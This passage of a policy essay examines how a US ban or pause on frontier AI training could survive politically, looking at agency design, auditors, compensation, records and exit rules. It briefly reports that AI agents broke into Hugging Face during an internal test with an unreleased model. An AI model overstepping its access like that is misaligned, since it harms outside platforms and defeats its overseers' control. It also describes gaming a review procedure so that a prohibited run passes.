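*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) would create a cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of experts, to monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and enforce the ban on superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three less restrictive bills would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. That department also promotes American business, so under at least one of the bills, the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary might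 have to block a product that the department would otherwise help to sell abroad.

Congress has separated promotion from regulation before. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both for nuclear power, and gave the regulatory work to a new commission. The split removed a conflict of interest, but it does not show that separation alone makes rules last. The Civil Aeronautics Board was also a dedicated agency, and it protected the established airlines from competition for forty years.

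Because a pause limits training, the agency enforcing it would need authority over models long before customers could use them. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems. But the bill covers only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and a model still in training has earned nothing. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

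An agency with too little work could also be a problem. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an article about a California bill, Ball imagines an agency that exists to prevent AI catastrophes but finds few to prevent, and whose staff want to prove their value. When parents start using AI to teach their children at home, the teachers' unions complain, and legislators encourage the agency to investigate the models involved. If the agency cooperates, the legislators give it more staff and wider powers. Ball expects doctors, lawyers and other established groups to apply similar pressure.

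These groups would be strong defenders of a pause, but they would want protection from competition and would keep defending the pause after the danger that justified it had passed. Congress could limit the agency's authority to systems near or above the ceiling and give it no power over how people use other models. This limit would keep the agency closer to its purpose, but the pause would lose some powerful allies.

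### Paid verification and safety research

On Patashnik and Zelizer's theory, a pause could gain defenders if someone were paid to provide a service it requires. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Two of the three Commerce Department bills would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Private auditors could lobby for the law more freely than government evaluators, but they would depend more on the companies they examined.

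Whether auditors would defend a pause depends on how they earn their fees. To use invented figures, suppose an audit firm charges $2 million for each new frontier model and examines ten a year. A complete halt would reduce its annual income from $20 million to nothing. If the law instead required quarterly inspections of 40 large data centres at $200,000 each, the firm would earn $32 million a year for as long as the pause lasted. Auditors should therefore be paid during a pause to check that no prohibited training is under way.

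Auditors might also become too friendly with the companies. An auditor has a reason to overlook violations if the company it inspects can dismiss it. Congress could fund the audits through a levy on the companies and let the agency choose and rotate the auditors, so that companies could not reward a lenient auditor with more work.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, fears that safety rules will protect large companies from competition. It uses the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the bans. In AI, safety advocates could make the moral case for rules that established developers support because the rules hurt smaller rivals. For example, a $5 million audit costs a company with $10 billion in sales 0.05 per cent of its revenue, but costs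 one with $100 million in sales 5 per cent.

This objection applies more to audits than to a ceiling, which burdens the leading developers most. Exempting small developers whose systems are well below the ceiling would answer much of it. R Street prefers private governance and cites insurers and credit-rating agencies as businesses that suffer if their judgements prove unreliable. But before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed, and the sellers of those securities were paying them.

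Public money for safety research could create another group of defenders, much as the stockpile programme did at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Researchers would have a reason to defend the pause if their funding depended on it. They would also have a financial reason to keep concluding that the safety problem was unsolved. Some might oppose the pause anyway because they want more capable models to study.

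### Transition support tied to compliance

Support for the losers would work best if it made returning to frontier training more expensive, which the money that kept the nuclear laboratories ready to test did not do for testing. An AI law could provide money for companies to convert training computers to other uses and retrain staff, and require them to repay it if they resumed prohibited work. In the formula above, the conversion would increase R and the repayment requirement would increase S.

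Leaving existing models in use would increase D, because the companies would have more business that a new model could displace. It would also keep customers from opposing the pause. Casar said his bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call, but its ban on modifying covered systems would still affect those customers. A narrower rule could allow routine changes that add no dangerous capability, although inspectors would then have to judge which changes were routine. But leaving existing models in use would also bring in revenue that helps pay for the campaign against the pause.

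Compensation might be the least popular of the six features. AI companies are very rich, and many supporters of a pause want them to pay more to the public. The U.S. Senate bill would keep its data-centre moratorium in place until new laws ensured that the wealth from AI was shared and that new data centres received no government subsidies. Legislators who want those terms are unlikely to vote for payments to OpenAI, but they might accept help for construction workers, small suppliers and businesses that had to replace an AI product. These groups have less influence than the leading developers, but their complaints would probably win more public sympathy.

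Funding for compensation would have to be secure from the start, unlike the payments Congress promised airline workers in 1978. A levy on developers could fill a separate fund before the pause took effect. Even then, recipients might exaggerate their losses or lobby to keep their payments after finding other work. Companies that expected compensation might also expand before the deadline to qualify for more.

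### Records that make avoided harm visible

Voters rarely notice prevention, and an agency cannot count the catastrophes a pause has prevented. But the agency could publish the number of illegal training runs inspectors stopped, the dangerous behaviour they found in existing models, and accidents that nearly became serious. Safety groups and journalists could use these records in elections, as Ralph Nader used congressional voting records.

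The quarterly reports required by the U.S. Senate bill would list each AI data centre's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, among other things. None of the required items concerns the dangers of the models themselves. The reports would help people who opposed a local data centre, but not anyone trying to show that limiting AI had made the country safer.

A requirement to keep records can survive a change of government. In December 2020, the federal government told agencies to list their uses of AI. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) found in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that this requirement was still in place after new policies in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 policy also required agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out, but its 2025 replacement dropped both requirements. The lists may have lasted because they did not restrict anyone.

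Gaikwad and colleagues warn that public records can win trust for a government before people have any way to challenge its decisions. A pause could avoid this by allowing state governments or citizens to sue when the records showed a violation. Defenders could then act on the information, although companies could also use the courts to attack the law.

Published tests carry another risk, because rules that expose open violations can also make hidden abuse easier. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models what happens when a successor government with different aims inherits fixed, reviewable procedures. In the model, some actions are clearly legal, some are clearly illegal, and others are open to dispute. A review procedure has to pass or flag each disputed action. The more stable and detailed the procedure is, the more easily the successor can learn which disputed actions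 will pass.

Peterson studied governments that use AI in their own administration, but a similar problem could arise in a pause. A developer, or an official who wanted to help one, could learn how to describe a prohibited training run so that it passed review. The agency could make this harder by changing some tests without notice and publishing the results afterwards, but outsiders could not check the tests until then.

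If a pause worked well and inspectors found no violations for three years, opponents would say the danger had been exaggerated. Regular tests of existing models would help answer them if the tests kept finding reasons for concern. If the tests stopped finding any, that would be a reason to reconsider the pause.

### Broad enactment and a rule for ending the pause

A law that both parties help to pass is less at risk from the next election. Even if every Democrat in the next Congress supported a pause, passing it would take the votes of four Republican senators. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, adds that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

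Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that the share among Republicans is almost as high. But he expects that supporters of a bill strong enough to matter would struggle to override a veto at current levels of concern, and that they might have to weaken the bill until it achieved little.

The features that make a pause durable would also make it harder to enact. A new department would threaten the power of existing congressional committees, and a levy would give companies another reason to object. After a frightening accident, legislators could agree much faster on a one-page moratorium. One way to avoid this problem is to start with measures that already have wide support. Wiblin suggests that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports might win large majorities in both parties. These measures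 would create records and experienced officials before any ceiling took effect, but they would not restrain development in the meantime, and the industry would keep growing.

Once a broad coalition had passed a pause, the voting rules for passing it would also help protect the pause from repeal, but not from funding cuts.

The law would also need a fair way to end. A pause can last too long, just as sugar subsidies have continued after any good reason for them was gone. Auditors might defend it to keep their fees, and companies might defend it to keep customers they would otherwise lose to better products. Everyone else could lose medicines or other benefits that safer development would have brought.

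The data-centre moratorium in the U.S. Senate bill would be especially hard to end on its own terms. New laws would first have to require safety approval for AI products, protect jobs and spread the industry's wealth. For new data centres, they would also have to prevent higher electricity bills, protect the environment, give communities a veto, forbid subsidies and guarantee union jobs. If Congress had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each of these eight conditions independently, its chance of agreeing on all of them would be

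0.8^8 ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. Each condition gives a different group a reason to defend the moratorium, but most have nothing to do with whether advanced AI is safe. A later Congress could also ignore the conditions and simply repeal the law.

A better exit rule would depend on the danger. Every two years, for example, a panel could judge whether developers had met safety standards set in advance. If they had, the ceiling would rise unless Congress voted to keep it, and if they had not, it would stay without a vote. Nobody who received money under the pause could sit on the panel. People would fight over the panel's members and standards instead, but opponents could not end the pause just by waiting for a bad year.

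Supporters would have to agree on those standards before the law passed, and they want different things. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Ball, who signed an open letter calling for slower progress. He and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio want superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and strong public support for it. A vague exit rule would keep both camps in the coalition but leave officials to settle the disagreement later.

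### Leicht's objection to the coalition

Leicht thinks even people who worry mainly about catastrophe should oppose a pause, because they would not control the law that Congress passed. A pause appeals most to populists on the left and right, whose joint proposals seldom win 60 votes in the Senate. He notes that moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the data-centre moratorium within hours.

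He expects that if a pause did pass, many of its supporters would care more about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, which have larger constituencies than catastrophic risk. When these causes conflicted with safety, the safety advocates would lose, and the final law might leave out export controls or limits on what companies do internally. Politicians would also want a victory before the next presidential primaries, so they would pass the domestic restrictions and promise to negotiate a treaty later.

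Leicht considers this outcome worse than no pause. He thinks the present situation is fortunate because a shortage of computing power limits how fast AI can advance, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If an American pause pushed money and talent abroad, development might resume under governments less open to public pressure.

The reply *contra leicht on ai pauses* objects that Leicht treats a pause as drawing a new future at random from a fixed set of possibilities, which looks like a bad bet if the present is better than average. But a pause is supposed to change the possibilities, for instance by giving researchers more time. A comment on the post points out that the data-centre bill already contained export controls.

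That bill's text nevertheless supports part of Leicht's argument. Its export ban would apply to every country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. Those laws must cover union jobs, electricity bills and subsidies as well as AI safety, so the ban would probably apply to close allies too. The bill would also stop the construction of data centres but allow companies to train more capable models in their existing ones. The September bill from Sanders and Casar shows that an alternative is possible, since it restricts training directly, but that bill has not yet been through the bargaining that Leicht fears.

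Some supporters of stricter rules already prefer a different approach. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised Sanders and Casar but did not endorse their ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, called for something "more measured", Roll Call reports.

Drafters could respond to Leicht by delaying the ceiling until named countries had adopted similar limits. This would prevent Congress from passing the domestic half alone, but it would give those countries a veto over when the pause began.

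Leicht's own plan starts with transparency and whistleblower protection, then builds a closely supervised market for independent audits, and adds narrow rules where the audits find problems. The plan might help prepare for a pause, although he did not design it for that purpose, by creating auditors and officials with an interest in safety rules before anyone tried to impose a ceiling. In August 2026 he was still sceptical of a pause but thought a coordinated slowdown might work, according to ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis*. The SAFE AI Act would allow one version of a slowdown by letting the regulator limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

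### A worked comparison with invented numbers

The example below uses invented numbers to compare a bare moratorium with a ceiling that has all six features. The moratorium bans all large training runs and expires unless Congress renews it each year. The ceiling has no expiry date and ends under the exit rule described above.

Each group's stake is what it gains or loses from the law, in billions of dollars a year, with losses counted as negative. The public's stake is what people would pay for the lower risk. A group's organisation score, from 0 to 1, is the share of its stake that it can turn into political pressure. Its political weight is its stake multiplied by its organisation score.

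| Group | Law | At enactment | Year two | Year five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Moratorium | −40 × 0.9 = −36 | −50 × 0.9 = −45 | −60 × 0.9 = −54 |
| | Ceiling | −40 × 0.9 = −36 | −30 × 0.9 = −27 | −20 × 0.9 = −18 |
| Followers | Moratorium | −10 × 0.5 = −5 | −10 × 0.6 = −6 | −10 × 0.6 = −6 |
| | Ceiling | +10 × 0.5 = +5 | −5 × 0.6 = −3 | −10 × 0.6 = −6 |
| Chip and data-centre firms | Moratorium | −20 × 0.8 = −16 | −15 × 0.8 = −12 | −10 × 0.8 = −8 |
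| | Ceiling | −20 × 0.8 = −16 | −10 × 0.8 = −8 | −5 × 0.8 = −4 |
| Auditors and safety researchers | Moratorium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Ceiling | +2 × 0.5 = +1 | +4 × 0.75 = +3 | +5 × 0.8 = +4 |
| The public | Moratorium | +100 × 0.6 = +60 | +100 × 0.1 = +10 | +100 × 0.05 = +5 |
| | Ceiling | +100 × 0.6 = +60 | +100 × 0.15 = +15 | +100 × 0.1 = +10 |
| **Total** | **Moratorium** | **+3** | **−53** | **−63** |
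| | **Ceiling** | **+14** | **−20** | **−14** |

Both laws pass after an accident that draws unusual public attention. By year two, most people have stopped paying attention. Under the moratorium, the leaders expect an early end and keep their teams ready, so they have more to gain from repeal each year. Under the ceiling, they convert equipment and move staff. In year five, their $20 billion stake in repeal could be $45 billion in profit from new models, minus $10 billion in lost sales of existing products, $10 billion in restarting costs and $5 billion in forfeited support.

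Suppose that Congress renews an expiring law only if the total is above zero, and that a permanent law can be repealed only if the total is below −30, because new legislation is hard to pass. The moratorium then lapses by year two, while the ceiling survives even though its opponents still outweigh its defenders in both later years.

In this example, the ceiling would need both its constituencies and its legal form to last. If Congress had to renew it every year, it too would lapse by year two. Opponents would be strong enough to repeal the moratorium even if it had no expiry date.

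The auditors and safety researchers add only 3 points in year two. The leaders account for 18 of the 33 points that separate the two laws, because they have less to gain from repeal under the ceiling. If they kept their teams ready under the ceiling too, and their stake grew to −50, the total would fall to −38 and Congress would repeal the law. Tripling the auditors' and researchers' strength would raise the total only to −32, still too low to prevent repeal.

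The result also depends on other countries. If a foreign company passed the ceiling in year two and doubled what American leaders stood to gain from repeal, the total would fall from −20 to −47.
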